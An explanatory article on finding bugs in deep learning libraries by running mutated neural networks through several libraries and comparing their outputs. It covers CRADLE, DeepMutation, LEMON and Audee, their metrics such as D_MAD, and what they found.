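# Mutated neural networks as tests for deep learning libraries

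## Background to 2019: models as test inputs and disagreement as the sign of a bug

Programmers use deep learning libraries such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore to build, train and run neural networks. These libraries contain bugs, some of which change what a network computes without producing an error message. One family of methods for finding bugs uses neural networks as the tests. A tester alters a working network by a fixed rule, runs the result and looks for signs that the library has miscalculated. *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* (2026) describes the cycle that tools of this kind share. Each tool picks a network, a rule and a place to apply it, builds and runs the altered network, and then uses the outcome both to spot failures and to choose what to try next.

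The main alternative to testing with whole networks is to call the library's functions one at a time with many different arguments. Whole networks exercise interactions between functions that single calls miss. But the parts of a network have to fit together, and *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026) points out that this narrows the range of inputs each function receives.

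### From a model definition to an output

A programmer who builds a network in PyTorch names the layers, such as a convolution, then a reshaping step, then a linear layer, and the library does nearly all the arithmetic. *Deep Learning Library Testing*, a survey by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), divides the library's work into stages. The framework, the part the programmer deals with, turns the program into a graph of connected computations. A compiler then rewrites the graph to make it run faster. In the survey's example, it drops the reshaping step as redundant and turns the convolution into a matrix multiplication. Finally, a hardware library such as Nvidia's cuDNN maps the calculations onto the processor.

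A mistake can enter at any of these stages and can affect many networks. Every network with a convolution calls the same convolution code, so a fault in that code affects every network that calls it with the values that trigger the fault. *CRADLE* (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) ran 30 published networks and found that two bugs in the handling of convolution parameters affected 18 of them. A crash is visible, but in what Zhang and colleagues call a numerical bug, the library takes a valid input and returns a wrong value, which carries into every later calculation.

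### A small network and its mutant

A network that sorts small colour photographs into cats, dogs and horses takes a tensor as input, which is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. One picture of 8 by 8 pixels makes a four-dimensional tensor of shape (1, 8, 8, 3), for one picture, eight rows, eight columns and three colour channels. The tensor's data type determines how the computer stores each number. The type float32 uses 32 bits per number, while float16 uses 16 and is less precise.

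The first layer, a convolution, slides two filters of 3 by 3 pixels over the picture and produces a tensor of shape (1, 6, 6, 2). The second layer arranges those 72 numbers in a row. The third, a dense layer, combines them into three scores, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Layers have weights, which are numbers that training sets, and parameters, which are settings that the programmer chooses, such as the filter size. An operator is one computation that a library offers, such as convolution or addition. In high-level interfaces such as Keras, programmers use operators through layers, and one layer may call several operators.

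Now suppose a tester inserts a batch normalisation layer, which rescales numbers to a common mean and spread, right after the convolution. The original network is the seed model, the insertion is the mutation rule, and the altered network is the mutant. Batch normalisation leaves the shape at (1, 6, 6, 2), so the mutant still runs. If the tester had instead inserted a layer that reduces each 6-by-6 grid to its average, the shape would have shrunk to (1, 2), and the dense layer, which needs 72 numbers, would have raised an error. *COMET* (2022), a paper on a later tool, lists the requirements that mutations most often break: the number of tensors a layer takes, the number of dimensions they have, matching shapes where two tensors merge, and the data type the layer was set up for. A mutant that respects the documented requirements is called legal, and if an illegal mutant fails, the tester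 is at fault.

Code coverage is the share of a library's lines or branches that the tests execute. In a library of 1,000 lines, a seed model that runs 200 of them gives 20 per cent coverage. If a mutant adds batch normalisation and so runs 40 more lines, the two models together cover 24 per cent. A mutant that differs from its seed only in its weights usually adds no coverage, because it runs the same lines on different numbers. It may still expose a bug, because a line can give wrong results only for certain numbers.

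### Two uses of mutation

Mutation began as a way to grade a set of tests, long before deep learning. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a proposal by Lipton in 1971, which DeMillo and others expanded in 1978. A tool makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each (a minus sign in place of a plus, for instance) and runs the tests on every faulty copy, or mutant. A mutant is "killed" if some test gives a different result on it than on the original program. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the total, so tests that kill 80 out of 100 score 0.8, and the 20 survivors indicate where the tests are weak.

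Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to neural networks in *DeepMutation*. Their mutants also contain planted faults, and they use them to grade a collection of test data, such as labelled photographs. Eight of their rules for making mutants change the training data or the training program, so the network has to be trained again. Eight others change the trained network directly, which takes much less computation.

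| Model-level rule in DeepMutation | Effect on the network |
|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | Adds random noise to weights |
| Weight shuffling | Reorders a neuron's incoming weights |
| Neuron effect blocking | Sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero |
| Neuron activation inverse | Flips the sign of a neuron's value before its activation function |
| Neuron switch | Swaps two neurons within a layer |
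| Layer deactivation | Removes a layer's effect, if its input and output shapes match |
| Layer addition | Adds or duplicates a layer, under the same condition |
| Activation function removal | Removes the activation function of a whole layer |

Ma and colleagues adjusted the classical score because a large set of photographs kills nearly every mutant. For each mutant, they count the classes in which it misclassifies at least one example that the original network got right, then divide the total across all mutants by the number of mutants times the number of classes. They also discard mutants that err on more than 20 per cent of the data. In their experiments on two standard image collections, test data spread evenly over the classes scored higher than data drawn mostly from one class, as one would hope for a measure of quality.

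When the library is under test, the mutant becomes the test input, and the suspected fault is in the software that runs it. It hardly matters whether the mutant still classifies images correctly, as long as every correct library computes the same answer from it. DeepMutation's limit on error rates has no obvious purpose here, and neither does its concern with faults that a developer might plausibly make.

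Later tools still adopted its rules. According to *DevMuT* (2025), the existing mutation-based tools took their rules directly from work on testing models. Mu and colleagues name DeepMutation and its successor DeepMutation++ as the source for LEMON, the 2020 tool that mutates models to enlarge disagreement between libraries. The rules' conditions on layer shapes help to keep mutants runnable, but nobody designed the rules to reach unused parts of a library. Shuffling a neuron's weights, for example, may change many of the network's outputs while leaving the executed code almost unchanged.

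### The oracle problem

Every test needs a test oracle, a rule that decides whether the result shows a bug. This rule is easy to write for a program that sorts a list, but not for a neural network, because nobody can work out by hand what millions of multiplications should give. Comparing the output with the image's label is not a reliable test of the library either, because the network itself makes mistakes. Pham and colleagues give the example of a network that reads handwritten digits and receives a picture of a 1. The network may well return 7 even when the library is correct. A faulty library may make it return 9, or 1 by accident, in which case the comparison would miss the bug.

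Differential testing does not require the tester to know the correct output. The tester runs the same input through two or more comparable implementations and treats the output of each as a provisional oracle for the others. Correct deep learning libraries do not agree to the last digit, so different answers from the same network with the same weights do not by themselves prove that a library is wrong.

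Small differences between libraries' results are normal because computers round numbers and libraries order their sums differently for speed. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Pham and colleagues found that two of their libraries always gave slightly different values, with gaps from 10⁻⁵ down to less than 10⁻¹⁰. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), who test deep learning compilers, do not count close but unequal results as bugs.

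Testers look for crashes, where one library fails and another runs, and for NaN bugs, where one returns "not a number" or infinity and another returns ordinary values. They can detect both without a threshold, but they need one for inconsistencies, which are numerical differences too large to attribute to rounding. Much of the trouble with the method comes from choosing that threshold. Comparing libraries also misses mistakes that they share and raises false alarms when they merely follow different conventions. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that put the false-alarm rate of model-level differential testing as high as 58 per cent.

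### CRADLE: one network, several libraries

The first model-level tool to work this way was CRADLE, which relied on Keras, a high-level interface that in 2019 could run its calculations on any of three libraries: Google's TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK, and Theano. The same saved network, with the same weights, could therefore run on all three unchanged. Each library, together with the code that connected it to Keras, was called a backend. CRADLE ran the 30 published networks, without mutating them, on data from 11 collections under 15 versions of Keras, and compared the outputs of each pair of backends. It did not test training, because the random choices involved in training would produce differences of their own.

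The runs produced 361 inconsistencies. Many were the same disagreement recurring in successive Keras versions, and grouping them by their pattern of distances left 104. The team traced these by hand to seven bugs. Another five bugs caused crashes, for a total of 12, none of which Keras's own test cases had caught. Only three of the 12 were previously unknown. The team counted an inconsistency bug as already fixed if a later version of Keras contained the repair, so many of the bugs were ones that developers had already dealt with. The result is useful evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it finds bugs others miss.

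One of the newly found bugs shows how hard such errors can be to notice. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean from each number and divides by a measure of spread, adding a small constant ε to avoid division by zero. The divisor should be √(variance + ε), but the code connecting Keras to CNTK computed √(variance) + ε. With ε at 0.001 and a variance of 1, the two divisors are about 1.0005 and 1.001, too close for anyone to notice. With a variance of 0.0001, they are about 0.033 and 0.011, which makes the layer's output about three times as large as it should be. One well-known image classifier gave inconsistent classifications for 580 of 5,000 sampled photographs. It identified a petri dish correctly when run on TensorFlow but classified it as an analog clock on CNTK.

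Overall accuracy can completely hide disagreement between backends. A dog-breed classifier affected by the same bug scored 29.9 per cent on both backends. They disagreed on individual pictures, but their errors happened to balance out. The labels also don't show which backend is at fault. In one case, the faulty TensorFlow backend correctly labelled a picture of bananas, while CNTK, which was not at fault, labelled them as tennis balls.

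### How large is a disagreement?

CRADLE measures the distance between outputs in two ways. The first applies only to classifiers and uses the rank each backend gives the true class. A backend gets 16 points if it ranks the true class first, 8, 4, 2 or 1 if it ranks it second, third, fourth or fifth, and 0 if it ranks it lower. The distance is the difference between the two backends' points. For the petri dish, it was 16, the maximum.

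Later tools adopted the second measure, D_MAD, which also works for networks that output quantities such as a steering angle. Let O be the true answer, and let Y and Y′ be the outputs of two libraries, each a list of N numbers. The mean error of Y is

δ(Y) = (|Y₁ − O₁| + … + |Y_N − O_N|) / N

and the measure is

D_MAD = |δ(Y) − δ(Y′)| / (δ(Y) + δ(Y′)).

It runs from 0 to 1. Pham and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2; *COMET* uses 0.4, a value it takes from earlier work.

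In the earlier example with cats, dogs and horses, the correct output for a photograph of a dog is (0, 1, 0). Suppose one library outputs (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the other (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Their mean errors are 0.4/3 and 1.2/3, so D_MAD is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5. This exceeds the threshold of 0.4 and counts as an inconsistency, which is reasonable even though both libraries classify the photograph as a dog.

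If the second library instead outputs (0.2, 0.8, 0), the two lists differ by 0.1 in two places, far more than rounding explains. But both have a mean error of 0.4/3, so D_MAD is 0. The measure compares only how far each output lies from the truth, and two outputs can lie equally far from it in different directions. D_MAD is also 0 if the true steering angle is zero and one library steers 0.2 radians to the left while the other steers 0.2 radians to the right.

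The opposite failure occurs when both outputs are nearly right, because D_MAD depends only on the ratio of the errors. Mean errors of 0.001 and 0.003 give 0.002/0.004, which is again 0.5. Errors of 0.000001 and 0.000003 also give 0.5, although the gap between them is no larger than the rounding differences that CRADLE recorded. If one library matches the truth exactly, D_MAD is 1 however small the other's error is.

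When a classifier's outputs add up to one, the mean error depends only on the probability given to the true class, and D_MAD reduces to |p − p′| / (2 − p − p′), where p and p′ are the two libraries' probabilities for that class. The measure is least sensitive when these probabilities are low. A change from 0.9985 to 0.9955 scores 0.5, which is above the 0.4 threshold and is flagged, while a change from 0 to 0.5 scores 0.33 and is not. This matters more for mutants than it did for CRADLE's published networks, because a network with shuffled weights will often give the true class very little probability.

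CRADLE's own results gave reason for caution about D_MAD. On classifiers, it found 10 distinct inconsistencies, while the ranking measure found 98, and four of the 10 involved no change in the classification. Pham and colleagues intended D_MAD mainly for networks that predict quantities. The measure also assumes one output and one true answer to compare it with. Some of *COMET*'s mutants have several outputs, which *COMET* reshapes to a common shape and adds together. Adding them can cancel differences of opposite sign. Mu and colleagues extended the tests to tasks such as object detection. They expected many false alarms from D_MAD on the new networks and replaced it there with a version of the ratio CRADLE introduced for locating the faulty layer.

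### Which layer went wrong

Knowing that two backends disagree is not much help to a developer when a single run involves 781 calls to library functions, as it did for the classifier that mistook the petri dish. CRADLE therefore records the output of every layer on both backends and computes the mean absolute difference between them, δ_L for layer L. The largest difference is not necessarily where the trouble began, since each layer passes its error on to the next. The tool looks for the sharpest rise instead:

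R_L = (δ_L − δ_pre) / (δ_pre + ε)

Here δ_pre is the largest difference among the layers that feed into L, and ε, set to 10⁻⁷, prevents division by zero. Suppose the two backends differ by 0.000001 after the convolution, by 0.02 after batch normalisation and by 0.03 after the dense layer. The dense layer has the largest difference, but its ratio is only 0.5, compared with about 18,000 for batch normalisation.

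CRADLE highlights the layers whose ratio falls in the top quarter for that network, so every map highlights some layers, whether or not they are at fault. The first highlighted layer is more informative, since for four of the seven inconsistency bugs it was exactly the function that developers later repaired. For a fifth bug, the faulty function was among those highlighted, and for the other two, the highlights were only related to the repair. Zhang and colleagues object that differences carry over from layer to layer, making the method prone to both false alarms and misses. The ratio does allow for inherited differences, but only where a correct layer passes them on at roughly the same size. A correct layer that divides by a small number will magnify any incoming difference and appear faulty.

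Mu and colleagues take the absolute value of the ratio, so that sudden falls count as well as rises, and report an inconsistency only when the result exceeds 1,000. They use the ratio to decide whether there is a disagreement, whereas CRADLE used it to explain a disagreement that another measure had already found.

CRADLE could find only bugs that published networks triggered and that showed in the final output. Pham and colleagues defended using published networks by arguing that the bugs developers care about are those that affect real users. They also suggested that mutated networks might find more bugs, but left trying this to future work.

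## 2020: Mutating models to enlarge disagreement between libraries

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020) at Tianjin University took up the idea that the CRADLE team had left for future work. Their paper, *Deep Learning Library Testing via Effective Model Generation*, presented LEMON, a tool that mutates published networks and compares the results across four libraries. The paper won a distinguished paper award at a software engineering conference in November 2020, and COMET later adopted all of LEMON's types of mutation.

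LEMON's mutants have two purposes. They call library code in new orders and with unusual values, which may trigger bugs that published networks never reach. They may also enlarge an existing disagreement between libraries. Correct libraries differ slightly because of rounding, and on an ordinary network a bug may cause a difference no larger than that. For example, the batch normalisation bug that CRADLE found shows clearly only when the numbers entering the layer have a small spread. A mutant that sends such numbers into the layer would make the bug much easier to tell from rounding. Wang and colleagues therefore steer the search towards mutants on which the libraries disagree more.

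### Twelve mutation rules

Seven of LEMON's rules change whole layers or their activation functions. An activation function is a simple function that a layer applies to its results, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero.

| Whole-layer rule | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Layer removal | Deletes a layer | Its input and output shapes match |
| Layer switch | Swaps two layers | Both have the same input shape and the same output shape |
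| Layer copy | Inserts a duplicate after the original | The layer's input and output shapes match |
| Layer addition | Inserts a new layer | The new layer leaves the shape unchanged |
| Multi-layer addition | Inserts a sequence of layers | The sequence as a whole leaves the shape unchanged |
| Activation function removal | Drops a layer's activation function | None on shape |
| Activation function replacement | Puts a different function in its place | None on shape |

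The other five work on neurons and weights inside a layer: Gaussian fuzzing, weight shuffling, neuron effect blocking, neuron activation inverse and neuron switch. All five appear in DeepMutation, and none alters a shape.

The shape condition keeps most mutants runnable, but it also limits what the tool can build. In the small network that sorts cats, dogs and horses, the convolution and the two layers after it change the tensor's shape, so LEMON can neither delete nor copy them. Only the last step, which turns three scores into three probabilities, has matching input and output shapes. If LEMON inserts a batch normalisation layer after the convolution, it can later copy or delete that new layer too. LEMON can delete or copy more layers in large image networks, because many of them preserve shape, but the layers that reduce a picture to a list of scores mostly stay where the designer put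 them.

LEMON also mutates its own mutants. A network may gain a batch normalisation layer in one round, a second copy of that layer in the next, and shuffled weights in the round after that. Repeated mutation can produce models that no single rule could. It also makes them less like anything a programmer would write, and leaves a developer with more changes to check when the final model fails.

### One round of the search

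LEMON's guidance score, ACC, adds up the D_MAD values defined for CRADLE over every test input and every pair of libraries:

ACC(M) = Σ (over inputs i) Σ (over pairs of libraries a, b) D_MAD(i, a, b).

Four libraries make six pairs. With 1,500 inputs, ACC is a sum of 9,000 terms, each between 0 and 1.

The tool starts each round by picking a seed model from a pool. A model it has already picked c times has a weight of 1/(c + 1), and the chance of picking a model is proportional to its weight. Suppose the pool holds the original network, which the tool has picked three times, and two mutants, one picked once and the other never. Their weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so their chances are 14, 29 and 57 per cent. The tool is therefore more likely to pick models it has picked less often, whatever their ACC. Suppose it picks the unused mutant.

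LEMON next picks a mutation rule. It ranks the twelve rules by success rate, which is the number of times a rule has raised ACC divided by the number of times the tool has used it. It then applies a version of Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampling method that proposes random moves and accepts or rejects each one according to how good the result would be. LEMON draws a new rule and always accepts it if it ranks higher than the last rule used. Otherwise, it accepts the new rule with probability (1 − p)^(b − a), where a is the last rule's rank, b is the new rule's rank and p is 0.08. Suppose the last rule was layer copy, at rank 3, and LEMON draws weight shuffling, at rank 8. It accepts weight shuffling with probability 0.92⁵, or about 0.66. If it rejects that rule, it draws again. If it then draws layer addition, at rank 2, it accepts.

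The tool inserts the new layer, runs the mutant on every library and computes its ACC. A small example has three libraries and two photographs, one of a dog and one of a cat. On the parent model, the libraries give the dog's true class probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88, and all three give the cat's 0.80. Two of the six comparisons then have a D_MAD of 0.02/0.22, or 0.09, and the other four are zero, so ACC is 0.18. On the mutant, the dog gets 0.50, 0.50 and 0.20, and the cat gets 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40. Two comparisons now have a D_MAD of 0.23 and two have 0.20, so ACC rises to 0.86.

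Because the score went up, LEMON adds the mutant to the pool of possible seeds, with c = 0, and records a success for layer addition. The parent's count goes from 0 to 1. If the score had fallen, LEMON would not have used the mutant as a seed.

No single comparison in this example reaches COMET's threshold of 0.4, although ACC has more than quadrupled. ACC can rise through many small disagreements that nobody would report, and it can fall despite a large one. If one of four libraries goes completely wrong on one photograph, ACC rises by at most 3, because that library belongs to three pairs. A fall of 0.001 in each of the remaining 8,997 comparisons would lower ACC by about 9. The search would then reject the mutant, even though it had exposed a striking fault.

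ACC also inherits D_MAD's sensitivity to tiny differences between outputs that are nearly right. A mutation that makes a network extremely sure of its correct answers can therefore raise ACC by magnifying rounding differences, without any bug. Wang and colleagues intended the score to separate bugs from rounding, but on such networks it may make rounding look like a bug.

### How strongly the ranking steers

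With p at 0.08, LEMON has a 40 per cent chance (0.92¹¹) of accepting even a move from the best of the twelve rules to the worst. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues print keeps drawing rules until it accepts one, and this determines the long-run effect.

Write q for 1 − p and number the rules from 1, the best, to 12. The chance of accepting rule b after rule a is

A(a, b) = min(1, q^(b − a)).

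Since a refusal leads to a new draw from the same starting point, rule b comes next with probability A(a, b)/Z(a), where Z(a) is the sum of A(a, j) over all twelve rules j. If the ranking stays fixed, the tool chooses rule k in proportion to

w(k) = q^(k − 1) × Z(k) = (1 − p)^(k − 1) × Σⱼ min(1, (1 − p)^(j − k)).

Multiplying w(a) by the chance of moving from a to b cancels Z(a) and leaves the smaller of q^(a − 1) and q^(b − 1). This value is the same when a and b are swapped, so moves in the two directions are equally frequent and the shares stay constant.

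| Rank of rule | LEMON, redrawing after refusal | Textbook Metropolis–Hastings | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 12.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 8.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| 12 | 6.0% | 5.1% | 8.3% |

The textbook method treats a refusal as another use of the current rule. This favours good rules, because refusals are more common when the current rule is good. LEMON refuses about a third of its draws when starting from the best rule and none when starting from the worst. But it redraws after each refusal, so good rules don't get the extra uses. In a run of 100 mutants, the best rule is used about ten times and the worst about six.

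The ranking itself is uncertain after so few uses. A rule that raises ACC half the time has a 29 per cent chance of showing a success rate of 25 per cent or less, or of 75 per cent or more, over eight uses. So the tool slightly favours rules that have done well, but their records are often too short to show which rules are better. Any tendency LEMON has towards disagreement probably comes mainly from the pool. A mutant that raises its parent's score becomes a possible parent, while one that lowers it is not mutated further, so ACC can rise from one generation to the next even if the tool picks its rules at random.

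### Twenty releases and 24 bugs

Wang and colleagues tested five releases each of TensorFlow, Theano, CNTK and MXNet. Each of their five experiments compared one release of every library. The *LEMON* code page (2020) lists the 12 seed models. Ten classify images, from the small digit reader LeNet-5 to large networks such as ResNet50, and two predict sequences (a sine wave and stock prices). The tool made 100 mutants from each seed model. Running every mutant on 1,500 inputs in all four libraries requires about 7.2 million predictions per experiment, and the full set of experiments takes more than 48 hours.

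LEMON found 24 new bugs in the latest releases. Developers had confirmed seven of them and fixed one by the time of publication. The bugs LEMON found include one in MXNet's transpose operator, which reorders a tensor's dimensions, and one in Theano's two-dimensional convolution, Conv2D.

Twelve seed models in each of five experiments make 60 cases, and in 46 of these the mutants exposed bugs that their seed model had missed. This is good evidence that mutating published networks helps find more bugs, which Pham and colleagues had only been able to guess. It is weaker evidence that mutation is an efficient way to find them, because a hundred mutants add a hundred tests to the seed model, and another hundred published networks might also have found more bugs. The 60 cases are also not independent, since the five experiments ran the same seed models on successive releases of the same libraries,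 and a bug can survive from one release to the next.

Each library ran in its own environment, and the tool passed outputs between them through a shared database. TensorFlow, Theano and CNTK all ran under version 2.2.4 of the Keras interface, but MXNet needed a separate edition. A disagreement between MXNet and the others could therefore come from the libraries or from differences between the two editions of Keras.

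### Which of the four libraries are still maintained

Of the libraries LEMON tested, only TensorFlow is still developed under its old name. Microsoft (2019) announced in March that CNTK 2.7 would be the last main release, with no new features to follow and minor bug-fix releases only case by case. LEMON's most recent experiment used that version, so it tested a library that Microsoft had already wound down. MILA has stopped developing Theano, according to a notice on the library's code page (*Theano*), although the developers of PyMC continue the code as a separate project, PyTensor. The Apache Software Foundation retired MXNet in September 2023, according to its *Apache MXNet* page.

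TensorFlow has narrowed its scope too. In *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, Kuppala and Witcher (2026) say future work on it will be limited to security and bug fixes, updates to its dependencies, and critical fixes from outside contributors. They recommend Keras 3, JAX and PyTorch for new generative AI work.

A bug can't be confirmed until a developer looks at the report, and few people had reason to look at reports about CNTK in 2020. Seven confirmations out of 24 may therefore understate how many of the bugs were real. The experiments are also awkward to repeat, because they need Python 3.6 and TensorFlow 1.14 or older, and the team supplied a ready-made environment for only one of the five experiments. When Mu and colleagues re-ran the method for their 2025 study, they compared TensorFlow with PyTorch and ONNX instead.

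### Guided search against random search

Wang and colleagues also ran a random variant of LEMON, without the guidance. They report that the guided tool found more distinct inconsistencies overall and reached higher degrees of disagreement. However, the random variant did better on one pair of libraries.

The higher degrees of disagreement are unsurprising, because LEMON keeps the mutants that raise ACC, which is a sum of D_MAD values. Comparing D_MAD values therefore partly judges the tool by the score it optimises. The higher values show that the selection works, but the link from larger disagreement to more bugs needs separate evidence.

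The number of distinct inconsistencies is a fairer measure, but it is still not a count of bugs. CRADLE's results had shown that one bug can cause many inconsistencies, so an extra inconsistency may not be a new bug. The unguided variant also removes both the ranking of rules and the selection of mutants, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. The ranking changes the choice of rules so little that it probably does not explain much of the difference.

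In the evaluation, keeping the mutants on which the libraries disagreed more led to larger disagreements and usually to more inconsistencies to inspect. It did not establish whether this guidance would help a tester find more bugs in a fixed number of hours.

### Audee: changing parameters, inputs and weights

A second tool, *Audee* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2020), appeared two months before LEMON was presented. It keeps the order of layers but changes what goes into them. Its tests start from seven seed models (four image classifiers and three networks that read film reviews), which together use 25 common functions of the libraries. For each function, the team listed the parameters a programmer can set and the values to try, and Audee combines these at random. For example, a convolution might get five filters of 3 by 4 pixels in one variant and ten filters of another size in the next.

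Some of the values Audee tries are deliberately invalid, such as negative numbers or a filter of 0 by 0 pixels, to test how the library handles them. The library should give a clear error message, and a crash counts as a bug. LEMON, by contrast, has a shape condition that keeps mutants runnable.

If a variant shows nothing unusual, Audee uses a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding, to change the numbers in the variant's input, its weights, or both. The tool puts all the numbers it may change in one list. For the cats, dogs and horses network, the picture contributes 192 numbers and the weights 275, counting one constant for each filter and each final score, so the combined list has 467.

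The search begins with a population of such lists, each with random noise added. Audee runs them all, scores them and keeps the best. To refill the population, it picks two of the survivors as parents and builds a child by taking each number from one parent or the other. It then adds more noise to some of the children and starts the next round. The noise follows a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large values. Audee can use such large changes because it compares libraries with each other and doesn't need realistic photographs. Tools that test models have to keep changes small so that the altered photograph still matches its label.

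Selection is much harsher here than in LEMON. Lists that score badly disappear at the end of each round, while LEMON still chooses its worst mutation rule 6 per cent of the time.

### Two fitness functions

When the search targets disagreement, its fitness score is the mean absolute difference between two libraries' outputs at the logits layer, which holds the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities. If one library gives (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the other (1.4, 1.6, 0.5), the fitness is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or 0.4. Unlike D_MAD, this distance doesn't require the true answer, and it is above zero when the libraries' errors are equal in size but differ in direction. But it depends on scale, so multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 makes every difference 100 times larger, including those that come from rounding.

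This would be a serious fault if Audee used the distance to report bugs, but it reports an inconsistency only when the two libraries predict different classes, as in the example, where one favours cats and the other dogs. Scaling up the final scores does not change which is largest. However, the rule does not apply to networks that predict a quantity, and it misses large differences that leave the predicted class unchanged. When two classes are almost tied, Audee can also report a rounding error as an inconsistency.

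In one run, TensorFlow and Theano both correctly classified a handwritten digit as a 2, with a distance of 0.01 between their outputs. After Audee changed the image, the distance grew to 0.89 and Theano classified it as a 4. Changing the weights as well raised the distance to 1.95.

The other fitness function, meant to find NaN results, is the largest value in the logits layer minus the smallest. Guo and colleagues had noticed that extreme values usually come before a NaN. The softmax function, which produces the final probabilities, raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. In float32, any logit above about 89 makes that power too large to store, so the computer records infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. Pushing the logits apart makes this more likely, unless the library takes precautions.

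This search runs on a single library and does not check whether another would return an ordinary value. Some of its findings would therefore not count as NaN bugs in a comparison of libraries. Changing parameters alone led to NaN in 26 of 1,500 variants, on all three libraries that run under Keras, and in every case the cause was an exponential activation function that had received a large input. A library is also correct to return infinity when a number is too large for its data type, though developers may want a warning.

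### What Audee found

Guo and colleagues made 500 parameter variants of each seed model and ran them on up to 10,000 inputs. They drew 20 variants per seed model from those that showed no inconsistency and used them for the genetic search, with a limit of 30 minutes each. They tested TensorFlow 2.1.0, PyTorch 1.4.0, and the same releases of CNTK and Theano as LEMON's most recent experiment.

| What Audee changed | TensorFlow–CNTK | TensorFlow–Theano | CNTK–Theano | TensorFlow–PyTorch | Total |
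|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 182 | 199 | 136 | 25 | 542 |
| Inputs | 35 | 34 | 28 | 7 | 104 |
| Weights | 150 | 97 | 97 | 9 | 353 |
| Inputs and weights | 359 | 171 | 276 | 16 | 822 |
| All | 726 | 501 | 537 | 57 | 1,821 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that changing weights works better than changing inputs, and that changing both works best. Part of this advantage comes from how they count inconsistencies. They count several inputs that cause disagreement on the same network as one inconsistency, but they treat every new set of weights as a new network. Changing inputs can therefore find at most 20 inconsistencies per seed model and pair of libraries, while changing weights has no such limit. On one text-reading network, the combined search found 207 between TensorFlow and CNTK.

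The totals also count many disagreements twice, because when one of three libraries classifies a picture differently from the other two, the disagreement appears in two of the three pairs. That same text-reading network gave 303 inconsistencies between TensorFlow and CNTK, 285 between CNTK and Theano, and 32 between TensorFlow and Theano, which strongly suggests that CNTK was the library that differed. Guo and colleagues report that 15.49 per cent of parameter variants had inconsistencies. This figure is 542 divided by 3,500, so it treats each pair's result as a separate network. If the variants ran on all three Keras libraries, the true share is at most about 8 per cent.

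The small number for PyTorch is partly due to model conversion. PyTorch did not run under Keras, and the team's converter failed on four of the seven seed models. But even on the three models it converted, TensorFlow and CNTK disagreed 319 times, while TensorFlow and PyTorch disagreed 57 times.

Guo and colleagues compared Audee's ability to produce NaN results with that of TensorFuzz, an earlier tool that searches for unusual inputs. Over 60 TensorFlow networks, Audee produced a NaN in an average of 45.4 and TensorFuzz in 31.6, and Audee found its first NaN sooner. But Audee could change the weights as well as the inputs, and large weights easily produce large outputs. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of the fitness function from the benefit of changing the weights. Guo and colleagues did not run the same noise without selection for either NaNs or disagreement, so Audee's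 evaluation has no equivalent of LEMON's random variant.

### From 1,821 inconsistencies to five bugs

The most useful part of Audee's evaluation is tracing the likely causes of disagreements after the search. In a network of 158 layers, CRADLE would highlight 40, whereas Audee looks for the earliest layer whose rate of change (CRADLE's ratio R_L) exceeds 1,000 and then changes that layer's parameters one at a time. If the genetic search can no longer raise the layer's rate above 2, the old parameter value was a likely cause. Audee then replaces that value before checking later layers, so that it doesn't attribute to them an error inherited from an earlier layer.

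In one image classifier, the disagreement rate between TensorFlow and CNTK was about two million at a convolution layer. Changing how the layer padded the image's edges reduced the rate to 0.395. Changing the filter's step size, with the original padding, reduced it to 0.346. These results gave a developer two settings to examine in a single layer.

This procedure reduced the inconsistencies to 151 distinct combinations of layer and parameter, and the team checked each one in the libraries' source code. Bugs caused 68 of them. The other 83, or 55 per cent, came from different but valid design choices, and padding was a common example. When a convolution needs an odd number of extra rows or columns, TensorFlow adds the surplus on the right and at the bottom, while Theano pads both sides equally. The filter then starts on different pixels, which changes every later number. A large disagreement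 can therefore occur without a bug in either library, which is a problem for any search that treats size as a sign of a bug. The disagreement still matters to someone who trains a network in one library and runs it in another.

The team also looked at 20 inconsistencies that the procedure had filtered out. All came from rounding and had rates below 1.9, but they still changed the predicted class.

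Guo and colleagues counted 26 distinct bugs, of which 13 were crashes, eight were NaN bugs and only five showed up as inconsistencies. The analysis took more than 224 hours of work. Nine of the bugs were in Keras, eight in TensorFlow, four each in CNTK and Theano, and one in PyTorch. Developers had confirmed or fixed seven, about the same share as for LEMON. Mu and colleagues later re-ran tools of this kind and also saw few inconsistency bugs among many repeated crashes and NaN results.

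One of the five inconsistency bugs was in CNTK's depthwise convolution, which should process each colour channel separately. With uneven padding, CNTK used only the first channel. The bug caused no crash or NaN, so comparing CNTK's output with that of TensorFlow and Theano was a natural way to find it. The PyTorch bug was in average pooling, which replaces a small window of the picture with its mean. PyTorch checked that the last window began inside the picture, but only if the programmer had asked for padding. Without padding, a window could lie wholly outside the picture, and PyTorch divided by zero. PyTorch's developers fixed the bug.

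Sixteen of the 26 bugs came from missing checks for unusual cases. For example, TensorFlow accepted a filter of size zero and crashed, so its developers added an error message. These are real defects, but they differ from a convolution that returns wrong numbers without raising an error. A tester can find many of these missing checks by calling one function with a bad argument.

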